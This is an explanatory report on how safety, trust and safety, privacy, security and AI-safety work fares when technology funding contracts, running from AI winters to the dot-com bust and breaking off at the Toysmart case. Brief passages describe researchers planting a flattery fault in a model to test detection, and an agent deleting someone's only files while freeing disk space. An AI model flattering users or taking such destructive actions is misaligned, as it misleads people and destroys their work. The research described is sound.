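# What happens to safety and trust teams when technology funding contracts

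## What safety teams do and how they are paid for

Technology companies employ people to limit the harm their products can do. Some remove threats and child abuse material, some block payments made with stolen cards, and some check before launch whether an AI system treats one group of users worse than another. Most of this work costs money every month, and any revenue it brings in is hard to measure. A funding contraction is a fast, broad fall in the money available to a technology sector from investors, customers, donors or governments. When one happens, companies have to choose which of this work to keep funding.

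Those choices are easier to follow by task than by team, because companies often rename and rearrange their teams. A task can continue under a new team name, or stop while the old name stays on the organisation chart. A safety function is a task that limits harm from a technology, whichever team performs it.

### The kinds of work

Trust and safety teams write and enforce a company's rules against abuse, fraud and harmful content on its service. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study based on workshops with 33 people who do or research this work, dates the term "trust and safety" to 1999 or earlier and lists the auction site eBay among its early users. Content review is the part of the work that outsiders know. A typical reviewer works for a contractor in a lower-wage country and judges hundreds of posts a day, each in seconds, against rules that change often.

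Most trust and safety professionals do something else. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) makes this point when defining the field, before reporting interviews with 47 people who work or have worked in it. *Key Functions and Roles*, a guide from the field's professional association, TSPA, includes policy writers, engineers who build detection software, lawyers who answer police requests, and investigators who trace networks of abusive accounts.

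Fraud prevention often depends on choosing a threshold. Meta's automated systems estimate how likely an advertiser is to be a scammer, and the company bans the advertiser only at 95% certainty, the Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham found in internal documents. Likely scammers below that threshold pay higher advertising rates as a penalty. Setting the threshold at 95% rather than 80% lets more fraud through but keeps more revenue.

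Security staff protect systems from intruders. A typical task is to confirm a flaw that an outside researcher has reported, rank its severity and get it fixed. Microsoft's security response centre handled more than 11,000 such reports in 2025, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Privacy staff look after personal data. Before a launch, a privacy engineer might check what data a new feature collects, whether the company needs that data, and when the company will delete it.

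A responsible-AI team examines a company's AI products for unfairness, misuse and other harm, and usually works by advising the teams that build them. Microsoft holds a special review for products that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Software that decides who gets health care sooner would qualify. Microsoft counted more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026.

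Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. A researcher might plant a fault in a model, such as a habit of flattering the user, and test whether colleagues who do not know about the fault can find it. The result may improve a product next month, in some years, or never.

### Operational, advisory and mandated functions

Stopping each of these kinds of work has different effects, and for the cases, that difference matters more than the subject of the work.

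An operational function runs daily, and its absence shows at once. Fraud blocking is the clearest case because its failures appear in the accounts. *Hit by Fraud, Venmo Suffered a Big Loss and Shut Down Features* (Fleishman, 2018), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that fraud losses at Venmo, PayPal's person-to-person payment service, reached $40 million in the first quarter of 2018, 40% over budget, and that the company responded by limiting or shutting down some features. *Twitter Keeps The Layoff Trend Going For Its Trust And Safety Team* (Ali, 2023) quotes Twitter's head of trust and safety, who told the press during job cuts in January 2023 that the company had spared the people who moderate content "daily".

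A pile of unanswered user reports is visible within days, but the harm may take much longer to appear. A data scientist at Google told Blackwell that an online community can look after itself for a while without moderation, whereas people notice a wrong moderation decision immediately, and that this tilts companies towards doing less. Fraud can also take months to show up. In a talk transcribed by STVP (2024), a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, one of PayPal's founders recalled that the first chargebacks (card payments that the cardholder's bank reverses) usually turn up about six and a half months in.

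An advisory function gives advice that others may ignore. Ethics review and long-range research are usually advisory. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics in American technology companies and found that they had little authority over products. They got changes made mainly by arguing that a regulator would want the changes or that the changes would improve the product. Concerns that fitted neither argument tended not to lead to changes. The study is small, but its findings agree with a much larger body of work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practice, more than 120 of which reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Policy, design and user-facing jobs in the field were scarce,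 and the people in them often had little job security.

A mandated function is safety work that a law, regulator or binding contract requires. Much privacy work is mandated, and this seems to have shaped what staff care about. Deng and colleagues report that privacy came first in all four of the surveys that asked AI practitioners to rank their concerns, which they connect with existing privacy law. The same task can be both operational and mandated, as content review is wherever an online safety law requires it.

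Requiring a company to have a safety function does more to keep the function in place than to ensure the work is done well. In finance, hiring and health care, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws already apply, Deng and colleagues found that companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned it to anyone with the expertise to do it. In *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, Citron and Waldman (2026) see a similar pattern across the whole field. They argue that trust and safety is turning into compliance work, with "paperwork" replacing the older collaborations on safety, and that it only appears to be collapsing.

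### Three sources of money

Company budgets pay for nearly all content review, fraud prevention, security and privacy work, and for the alignment research that AI companies do in-house. These budgets shrink when revenue falls, when investors who used to tolerate losses start asking for profit, or when a young company cannot raise its next round. Safety teams are at a disadvantage when companies decide what to cut. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees often said that colleagues saw them as a "cost center" or, worse, as people who block new products. Blackwell explains that the costs of moderation are immediate and easy to observe, while the benefits build up slowly and appear only if the moderation works. A manager who must save money this quarter will find such spending easy to cut. Start-ups have the least room to keep it, since their survival is often in doubt.

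Grants from foundations and wealthy individuals pay for much of the alignment research outside companies and for many of the civil-society groups that monitor online platforms. A grant lasts for a fixed term, so recipients think in terms of runway, the number of months they can operate on the money they hold and are sure to receive. Grants shrink when a donor loses interest or when the donor's wealth falls, which can happen very fast if the wealth is in one company's shares or in a cryptocurrency. If the donor goes bankrupt, recipients may face a clawback, a legal demand to return money already paid.

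Safety groups without a company behind them can run out of money even in good times. IFTAS built moderation tools for the fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers, including tools against child abuse material. It ran out of money in 2025 and had to close many of its projects, according to *Twitter’s former Trust and Safety head details the challenges*, an account of an interview with Yoel Roth. Roth said this happened because people in this area largely volunteer their time, and at some point they have bills to pay.

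Governments pay for safety work directly when they fund university research or run their own testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have agreements with Microsoft to help test its models. This funding shrinks when a legislature cuts spending or a new administration has other priorities, so it depends more on elections and budget rounds than on the stock market. Governments can also legally require companies to pay for safety work. The cost then stays in the company's budget, but managers lose much of their freedom to cut it. Deng and colleagues found that staff who wanted resources for responsible-AI work often cited regulation, including laws not yet in force, because their superiors already took legal risk seriously.

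### How a team can end

Layoffs are the plainest way to cut safety work. In 2023 Meta laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, and then told safety staff to use less computing power so that more could go to virtual reality and AI, according to *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits*, an article on the Reuters findings. The order removed nobody, but it deserves as much attention as the layoffs because people who hunt for fraud among billions of advertisements can do little without computers.

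In a merger, the company moves the staff into another team. This can help if it puts safety specialists beside the engineers whose work they check. It can also end the safety work within a year, as the specialists take on their new manager's goals. The announcement reads the same in both cases, so a more useful sign is whether anyone still has the old task as their main job.

Outsourcing moves the work to a contractor, whose staff usually earn less and work further from the people who write the rules. It also creates new weak points. One of Blackwell's participants described a hurricane in the Philippines that cut the power and left no reviewers able to work. Automation replaces people with software, which works best on clear violations. A data science manager at Twitter told Blackwell that humans still handle the hardest cases because the software fails to detect them properly. A company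 that automates most of its review and then dismisses most of its reviewers may therefore lose the people it still needs for those cases.

A team can also keep all its members but lose its authority. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that in the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The article includes Meta's reply that this was not a hard limit. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from its riskiest advertisements, so a team that kept to the limit could have removed roughly 4% of that. Fortune (2025) adds that when enforcement staff proposed shutting down fraudulent accounts, Meta sought assurance that its growth teams would not object. The team's size would therefore have been a poor guide to what it could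 do, though this evidence doesn't prove that it once had more power.

A funding contraction can weaken a safety team's authority even if no one on the team is dismissed. When engineers could easily find another job, executives had to worry about upsetting them. In a 2020 phone call about one of Donald Trump's posts, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Trump, "I have a staff problem." An essay in Tech Policy Press uses the remark to argue that the influence of trust and safety workers has since declined along with the wider technology job market.

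For these reasons, a headcount can mislead. Suppose a company has 100 full-time safety staff, of whom 80 review posts and 20 test new products and can delay a launch. It dismisses 15 of the testers, then adds to the team's list 30 engineers who each spend one day a week filling in safety forms. The headcount has risen to 115, but working time has fallen to the equivalent of 91 full-time staff, and the company has lost three quarters of its testing capacity. If it then outsources the review of posts to a contractor that assigns 100 people to the work, the headcount drops to 35, although the number of people reviewing posts has risen from 80 to 100.

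The Star (2024) reported that Microsoft expanded its responsible-AI staff from 350 to 400 in 2023, but only "more than half" of them did the work full-time, and the additions included existing employees as well as new hires. The increase may have been entirely genuine, but we can't tell from the headcount alone.

### When money is the cause

Almost every company that cuts a safety team mentions costs, so that alone is weak evidence that a shortage of money caused the cut. Better evidence would be a fall in revenue or funding shortly before the cut, budget documents from the time that link the two, similar cuts at comparable companies that had no other upheaval, and rehiring once the money came back. It also helps to compare the safety cut with cuts across the company. If a company dismisses 10% of all its staff and 40% of its safety staff, a shortage of money can account for the 10%, but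 the other 30 percentage points reflect how its leaders ranked safety against other things they could have cut.

Thin staffing is weak evidence by itself. Blackwell's workshop participants were already describing chronic underinvestment in June and July 2022, before Elon Musk took over Twitter that October. She also notes that more than 660,000 of the nearly 760,000 layoffs at technology companies since March 2020 came after 14 April 2022, the day Musk announced his offer for Twitter. The timing could reflect Musk's example, but it fits at least as well with the US Federal Reserve's interest rate rises, which had begun a month earlier and made investors' money scarcer across the sector. However, Blackwell's observation that company profits kept soaring while the layoffs continued counts against the interest rate explanation.

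A new owner can cut a safety team because they disagree with its work or because they need the savings to pay for the purchase. If the buyer borrowed heavily, as Musk did to buy Twitter, both motives are present and hard to separate.

Safety work can become a political liability regardless of its cost. In January 2025, shortly before Trump's second inauguration, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking and greatly reduce automated content detection. The US government has since restricted skilled-worker visas for people involved in what it calls censorship, as another essay in Tech Policy Press recounts. Budget cuts and political pressure often coincide. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes 2023 as a year of huge layoffs and growing pressure on platforms to stop removing misinformation about Covid and vaccines.

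A change of strategy can end a team that is doing well. In the second half of 2024, a Meta team policing advertisements from China cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue from problem advertisements from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, after what an internal document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot" and a follow-up from Zuckerberg. Reuters could not establish what the pivot involved. Revenue was plainly at stake, but companies want more revenue in good years and bad. Meta was not short of money, so this case does not count as a funding contraction, which is a fall in what a company has to spend.

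In a boom, companies also hire more people than they need, expecting growth that may never come, and their safety teams grow too. If a cut returns a safety team to its size of two years earlier, and the amount of material to review is the same as it was then, users may be about as safe as they were. But if the service has doubled in size, the team has half as many people per post as it did two years earlier. Cuts are therefore best judged against staff and workload before the boom, but companies rarely publish either.

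## The AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s

An AI winter is a period in which funders lose faith in artificial intelligence and research money becomes scarce. Most histories count two, the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second beginning in 1987. Almost no AI safety teams existed in either period. Funding went to university laboratories, defence contractors and, in the 1980s, start-ups. The winters are therefore evidence about how a research field loses its funding and what its researchers do next, but not about how a company treats its safety staff. There was a small amount of safety-related work, and some of it continued through the second winter.

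### The Lighthill report

By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, was worried that AI was not delivering on its promises (Bushell 2025, *Brain boxes*). Meanwhile, the two main AI centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, were asking for expensive American computers. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had never worked on AI, to survey the field. He spent 39 days on it and charged £12.60 a day, according to papers cited by Agar (2020, *What is science for?*).

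The *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, opens with Lighthill's survey of artificial intelligence research and also prints four replies. Lighthill approved of research on automating particular jobs, such as reading printed characters, and of research that used computers to study the brain. Both had produced respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. He saw little value in the work meant to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots" and which included most attempts at general problem-solving. In his view, the main technical obstacle was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows far faster than the size of the problem. For example, choosing among ten moves at each of ten steps gives ten billion possible sequences.

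The survey was less independent than it looked. Agar found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in his Communications of the ACM column, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, writing that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. Staff there were already quarrelling over administrative duties and access to computers. In 1982 Lighthill was still defending the outcome, claiming that AI at Edinburgh had flourished after his report "while Michie moved to the sidelines". Scientific doubt, the price of computers and the dispute about Michie's laboratory all played a part, so a shortage of money alone does not explain what happened.

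Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, by Bushell's account. The field was already small. In his reply to Lighthill, Michie estimated that the American effort was at least 20 times the size of the British one. By the time Japan's national computing programme alarmed Western governments in the early 1980s, probably only one British university department could still do AI research and development, according to *Contemporary Cybernetics*, a summary of a later evaluation. Large-scale public funding took about ten years to return, with the £350 million Alvey programme of 1983, which covered computing in general.

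### Cuts at the US defence research agency

In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). During the 1960s it gave a few laboratories large sums with few conditions. One project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. DARPA's managers began asking for interim reports and tangible results.

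The clearest cut came in speech recognition. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, and it intended to fund five more years. A system from Carnegie Mellon University came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled at the outset how to test the systems, and some of DARPA's managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA ended it after the first five years. The second five would have been worth another $15 million at the same rate. When DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

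Elsewhere the American cuts were mild. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much". Haigh doubts that the first winter happened at all outside a few elite laboratories. Membership of SIGART, a society for people interested in AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, much faster than membership of its parent body. Joining a society costs little, so these figures measure interest better than income, but they are hard to reconcile with a collapse. American researchers mostly lost the freedom to spend defence money on questions with no foreseeable use.

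### Lisp machines and Strategic Computing

The second winter was much broader and followed a commercial boom in expert systems, which are programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection". The best-known commercial one, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into lists of parts to assemble. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, that Digital claimed XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But the rules needed constant upkeep. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford anything similar.

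Many developers wrote these programs in a language called Lisp and ran them on Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for the language. Manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 of them by 1988. The market collapsed in 1987 because cheaper general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could by then run Lisp well enough. An industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within roughly a year. Customers had switched to a better product, not run out of money, and the companies that depended on Lisp machines failed. As sales of AI products slumped, investors stopped backing AI start-ups of any kind.

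Government money shrank at about the same time. Strategic Computing was a ten-year, billion-dollar DARPA programme that began in 1983. According to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, it promised robotic vehicles for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-management software for the Navy. Early on, its budget was due to rise from $50 million to $95 million in one year, according to a trade-press story that Newman (1984) reposted as *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the land vehicle, the programme's flagship.

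Haigh blames both disappointing results and the Reagan administration's budget cuts. He also quotes Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), on how it ended: DARPA's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and moved computer research towards high-performance computing. Much of what AI lost therefore went to a neighbouring field in the same agency.

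Universities changed more slowly than companies. In *Between the Booms*, a third column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh finds no evidence that established AI professors left for other specialities in large numbers. Grants became harder to win, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Unlike people with permanent jobs, most people at the start of their careers could not wait for the money to come back. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and kept falling until about 1999.

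### Checking expert systems for nuclear plants

The most substantial safety-related work on AI in these years was called verification and validation. Verification means checking that a program meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does its job in practice. Suppose an expert system advises the operators of a power plant. One of its rules is to open a valve when pressure is high, and another is to keep that valve shut when temperature is high. Each rule looks sensible by itself, but they conflict when pressure and temperature are both high. A verifier searches the rules for such conflicts and for situations that no rule covers. A validator then runs the system on made-up plant emergencies and compares its advice with what an experienced engineer would do.

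The American nuclear industry began working on the verification and validation of expert systems before the second winter had fully set in and continued well into it. In 1988 the Electric Power Research Institute, the electric utilities' research body, published *Verification and validation of expert systems for nuclear power plant applications*, which judged that the techniques had advanced enough to build a method for nuclear use. A 1990 conference paper, *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications*, set out a plan to determine how far conventional methods would apply. It expected that certifying the knowledge base, the stored rules and facts, would be the hard part.

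The institute and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then jointly paid a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), to write guidelines. *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software* (Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, 1995), known by its report number NUREG/CR-6316, runs to eight volumes, the last of which is a bibliography. The user's manual contains 16 packages of guidelines and 11 sets of procedures, and the ones a developer should follow depend partly on the class of system and the stage of development. In a survey of existing methods, SAIC identified four ways to check an expert system without running it that an earlier review of conventional methods had missed. SAIC also developed a method for choosing test scenarios, which had "LICENSING" as one of its five basic categories, and tried it on two expert systems built for nuclear utilities.

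The regulator's demand probably made this work larger and more thorough, but it is much less certain whether the work would have stopped without it. The timing is consistent with the demand keeping the work alive, since the guidelines came out eight years after the Lisp machine market collapsed, when few investors wanted anything to do with expert systems. A nuclear regulator also has obvious reasons to care whether a plant's software gives sound advice. But the utilities' own institute had published on the subject years before the guidelines appeared and went on paying a share, and utilities that wanted to use expert systems had their own reasons to check them. Paying for guidelines is also weaker than requiring anyone to follow them, so the project itself was not a mandated function, though it served an industry with many mandated functions.

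A firmer conclusion is that the checking of expert systems for nuclear plants was unusually well protected from the AI winter by its source of funding, even without any legal requirement. Neither sponsor depended on AI investment or on DARPA's research budget. Utilities kept selling electricity and the commission kept overseeing reactors while AI companies failed.

### A call to arms with few recruits

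In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, University of Washington computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) took up questions much closer to present-day alignment research. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They asked how to define "harm" precisely enough for a program, how an agent could avoid harmful actions without impossible amounts of computation, how it should weigh its goals against the need to avoid harm, and when it should stop a person from hurting themselves.

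Their technical proposal gave a planning program standing constraints in addition to its goal. An agent told to free up disk space might delete the only copy of someone's work. A "don't disturb" constraint covering files with no backup would force it to reject that plan and find another. A weaker "restore" constraint would let the agent disturb something temporarily as long as it put things back. The approach is precise, but it protects only what somebody has thought to specify in advance.

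Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993) also drew on the fictional rules, examining what they implied for information technology. But Weld and Etzioni's call to arms produced no lasting research programme comparable to the work on expert systems for nuclear plants. Unwanted side effects became a standard topic in AI safety only around 2016, more than two decades later. In 2017 Etzioni published updated rules for AI, which Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 Laws of AI Updated* discusses. These were proposals for regulation, on matters such as legal responsibility and disclosure, and did not extend the 1994 planning work.

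There is little evidence that the winter caused this. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper appeared seven years into the second winter, so nobody cut an existing programme. Research on software agents was also gaining ground in the mid-1990s, as people began to do business over computer networks and hoped that agents would find them good deals. A more likely explanation is that agents in 1994 could do little damage. Weld and Etzioni warned that "society will reject autonomous agents" without credible means of making them safe, but society was not yet rejecting them. Unlike a nuclear utility choosing software for a plant, no customer or regulator of software agents needed an answer soon.

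### Safety work paid for by members

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was also independent of AI funders. Computer scientists in and around Palo Alto, California, founded it in the early 1980s because they were alarmed by the military's growing reliance on computers, especially in nuclear weapons systems. Its members criticised Strategic Computing while the programme was still expanding, arguing that software for autonomous weapons and battle management could not be reliable enough in situations its designers had not foreseen. They made similar arguments against the "Star Wars" missile defence plan. Some researchers outside the organisation also objected to such projects. Haigh writes that Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto partly because American computer scientists were working on Star Wars.

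CPSR relied heavily on members' dues, although it also received grants for particular projects. It could criticise DARPA, which paid many computer scientists' salaries, without risking a cancelled contract. It outlived Strategic Computing by about twenty years and dissolved in 2013. Dues could support a small office, a newsletter and expert volunteers, but hardly a laboratory or years of full-time research. They also depended on members' continued interest, and as the Cold War ended CPSR gave more of its attention to privacy and civil liberties. Its work was purely advisory, and the government had no obligation to act on it.

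### Carrying on under other names

At an AI conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the boom collapsed and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". Much of this came true. Programmers kept automating decisions with rules, but in the 1990s they called it business logic. Researchers who trained programs on data often described their field as machine learning or pattern recognition. The IBM group that made speech recognition work with statistical methods had never called its research AI, so it suffered little when the term fell into disrepute.

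British researchers had done something similar after Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh and largely agreed with the report, coined the term "cognitive science" in his reply and afterwards preferred it to "AI" for his own work. When public money returned in the 1980s, it paid for "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The new names also reflected differences in purpose and method. Longuet-Higgins believed that the value of AI lay in explaining the mind, and the statistical methods differed from expert systems. A new name helped most when the work also had a new customer or a different scientific purpose.

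Some safety work could continue outside AI when expert systems fell out of fashion, because verification and validation had come from ordinary software engineering. Most of the techniques in SAIC's user's manual were also valid for conventional software, so an engineer who had learned them for expert systems could find work there. The US standards agency published guidance on verifying and validating software for health care (NIST 1996), where reliability mattered regardless of AI's reputation.

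Weld and Etzioni's question of what counts as harm would have been harder to move to another field. A researcher could have presented the "don't disturb" constraint as a contribution to automated planning and perhaps won a grant for it. But a planning grant would reward faster or more general planners, and defining harm would be a distraction. Similarly, software testers can confirm that a program meets its specification without asking whether the specification is dangerous. A researcher who moves safety work into another field may therefore keep the methods and the salary but lose the part of the work that no one in the new field wants to fund.

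## The dot-com bust of 2000–2002: privacy, security and fraud teams

In the late 1990s investors put large sums into internet companies, many of which had never made a profit. Share prices peaked in March 2000. By October 2002 the Nasdaq, a US stock index dominated by technology companies, had fallen nearly 80% from its peak, according to Faster Than Normal's *The $1.5 Billion Explosion*. Unlike the AI winters, this contraction hit companies that already had staff working on security, privacy and fraud.

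The bust hit privacy, security and fraud teams at technology companies much harder than those at companies that only bought technology. A privacy officer at a start-up could see the whole company close, while a security manager at a bank had to defend a budget. Commerce One, which sold software for trade between businesses, took in $27.8 million in the second quarter of 2002, down from $101.3 million a year earlier, Knowledge at Wharton reported. Its shares fell from above $135 to less than a dollar. Revenue at the chip maker Intel fell by about a fifth in 2001. Companies that bought technology cut back far less. US companies' spending on information technology (IT) still rose 8% in 2001, according to an estimate by the research firm META Group that Hicks (2001) reported in *No IT Spending Upturn in 2002*. In 2002 it fell by an average of just over 3% across META's survey panel, according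 to Internet News' *META Paints (Relatively) Rosy Security Spending Picture*.

### Security budgets against the forecasts

Forecasters expected security to avoid the slump. In February 2002 the research firm Gartner predicted that sales of security software would grow 18% that year, from $3.6 billion to $4.3 billion, as Vision Systems Design reported. By June another firm, Vista Research, expected security spending to grow only 3%, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IT Security Spending to Rebound in 2003* (2003). Gartner later put growth at 9%, half its forecast, as Finlayson reported in *Gartner report puts Symantec at top of security pile*. Datamonitor, which counted a different set of products, put growth at 11–12%, according to Tech Monitor.

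Even 9% growth was a good result for 2002, when worldwide revenue from software of all kinds fell by slightly less than 1% (Gaudin, 2003, *Gartner Predicts Upturn in Software Sales*). But Symantec, best known for its antivirus programs, grew 40% and raised its market share from 15.1% to 19.4%. On those figures, it accounted for about two thirds of the market's growth, and its competitors together grew by only about 3.5%. Some of Symantec's gain may have come from buying smaller companies.

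META Group measured the share of companies that spent more than 5% of their IT budget on security software. The share was 18% early in 2001, rose to 33% in November 2001 and fell back to 23% in the next survey. META called the last two levels "similar", although they differ by 10 percentage points.

The share can also rise without anyone spending more. Suppose a company has an IT budget of $1 million and spends $49,000 of it, or 4.9%, on security software. If it cuts the total by 3% and leaves security alone, security rises to 5.05% of the budget and the company crosses META's threshold. Some of the increase from 18% to 23% could therefore come from companies that protected security spending from cuts but didn't increase it.

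A third research firm, Computer Economics, got results that seem to conflict. Its *Spending on IT Security Services and Products Continues to Increase* (2003) reports that security budgets rose less in 2002 than forecasters had expected, and that companies set aside less than 3% of the average IT budget for security, including staff. Yet every midsize and large organisation the firm asked about actual spending reported an increase since September 2001, and 22% reported an increase of more than half. The firm's explanation was that many companies had started from almost nothing and that some IT chiefs were taking money from other projects without formal approval.

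Both explanations are plausible, but a survey in which no one reported a cut deserves some suspicion. Andrew Baker, who had run internet operations at the test-preparation company Princeton Review, told Redmond Channel Partner that he lost about 40% of his planned security budget for 2002 because "the organization cited the economy".

The cuts were uneven within security too. Companies kept buying antivirus programs and firewalls, but largely curtailed vulnerability assessments, in which specialists look for weaknesses before an intruder finds them, and cut back on analysing records of suspicious activity. Assessments resemble advisory functions in that a company that skips one saves the fee and may never learn what it would have found. The evidence comes mainly from consultants who sold assessments. They were well placed to notice the fall in demand, but also had an interest in criticising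 it.

### Worms, terrorism and the economy

Three shocks to security spending came within about ten weeks. Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), spread through web servers in July 2001. The terrorist attacks on New York and Washington followed on 11 September, and a second worm, Nimda, appeared a week later. META's jump from 18% to 33% spans all three, so their effects cannot be separated by date alone. Companies' purchases are better evidence of each shock's effect.

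The bust came before the 11 September attacks and lowered total IT spending. META had collected the data for its 2002 forecast before the attacks, and they already pointed to a fall of 2–5% in US companies' IT spending, the first since its records began in 1982. The attacks then made companies more cautious. Hicks reports that 13% of US companies planned further IT cuts a week after the attacks, and 46% by 26 September.

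The attacks also shifted money within budgets, but often not to the people who defended computer networks. Bruce Murphy, chief executive of the security firm Vigilinx, complained that it had gone to "gates, guns and guards". Baker thought the attacks had helped disaster recovery far more than security, and META said the initial spending went mainly to backup and recovery software. If META's respondents counted that software as security software, a one-off burst of buying would explain much of the rise to 33% and the fall that followed.

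The worms are the most likely reason antivirus sales were strong, but they did not persuade every company to spend more. *Despite Threats, Security Awareness Lags* (Chen, 2001) describes a survey of 471 senior IT managers in which more than 46% of security budgets were due to shrink or stay level over the next 18 months, despite Code Red. None of these surveys compared companies that the worms had damaged with companies that had escaped, which would have been the best test. Most likely, the bust held security budgets down, the worms kept spending on basic protection growing, and the attacks mostly led to spending on recovery and guards.

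### The first chief privacy officers

Privacy staff had a shorter record with which to defend their jobs. The title of chief privacy officer was new in 2000, and CIO Australia's *Oh No, Not Another O!* put the number of people who held it in the United States at no more than 100. The Los Angeles Business Journal gave a similar figure in early 2001, when an analyst estimated that companies were filling one or two new posts a week.

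Some of these officers could change products. At AT&T, Michael Lamb stopped wireless services from using customers' telephone numbers as identification numbers, a practice that could have exposed the numbers to strangers. Others may have had little to do beyond public relations. Andrew Shen of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, called some of them "PR gloss".

Companies created many of the early privacy jobs in response to scandals. The internet advertising company DoubleClick, which tracked people's browsing, announced that it would buy Abacus, which held names, addresses and shopping records. Combining the two companies' data would have attached real names to browsing histories that had been anonymous. According to Carson's *DoubleClick*, the company's privacy policy had ruled this out until the company revised it. In February 2000, the Electronic Privacy Information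 Center complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Lawsuits and state investigations followed.

DoubleClick dropped the plan to combine the data and hired Jules Polonetsky, New York City's consumer affairs commissioner, as chief privacy officer. His team included a lawyer, a compliance officer and a technologist, and outside accountants audited the company's practices five times. The FTC closed its investigation without finding that DoubleClick had broken its privacy policy. Polonetsky later said that a crisis lets a privacy officer get approval for policies and staff that would otherwise take long persuasion. DoubleClick built this team while the market for internet companies was collapsing, so the threat from regulators and courts evidently outweighed the pressure to save money, at least for a time.

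Whether a privacy officer's post lasted seems to have depended largely on whether the company survived. Disney kept its internet group's privacy officer even as it closed Go.com, the group's web portal. Harriet Pearson still held the post at IBM in November 2001 and had just taken charge of a new council on privacy technology, according to eWeek's *IBMs Pearson* (2001). AllAdvantage, which paid people to view advertisements while it tracked their browsing, had a privacy officer who reported directly to the chief executive, but the company closed in early 2001. Excite@Home, which also had an active privacy officer, went bankrupt later that year. These are only a few cases, and a company that dropped the post had no reason to announce it.

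Privacy laws may also explain the growth in hiring. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required financial companies to explain how they shared customers' data, and rules under the health privacy law HIPAA required health-care organisations to name a privacy official. In April 2002 the lawyer Anne Wallace called the growth a direct effect of both, according to Alston & Bird's *Anne Wallace Highlights Importance of a Privacy Officer in HR Focus Article* (2002).

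Financial and health privacy laws explain the hiring of privacy officers at banks and hospitals better than they explain the first wave of hires. US Bancorp hired its privacy officer in August 1999, three months before Gramm-Leach-Bliley became law, after state regulators sued it for selling customers' financial data to telemarketers. DoubleClick and IBM were neither banks nor health-care providers. Disney hired its officer in June 2000, two months after new federal rules on children's data took effect, and those rules may have influenced the decision.

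The laws also did little for security budgets at first. Murphy said in January 2003 that both lacked strong enforcement and that companies might ignore them until somebody brought a case. A company can appoint a privacy officer quickly and at modest cost, but securing its systems takes years of spending. The laws probably mattered more to the later growth of the privacy profession. Companies sought privacy officers for nearly 20 years as new statutes arrived, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Privacy Leaders Confront Identity Crisis as AI Takes Hold* (2025), although some have since abolished the post or merged it with AI duties.

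### Toysmart's customer list

A failing company can stop caring about its reputation just as its customer data becomes one of the few things it has left to sell. Toysmart, an online toy retailer, was the first prominent case. From September 1999, its website promised that it would "never" share customers' personal information with a third party. This information included names, addresses, shopping preferences and children's birthdates.

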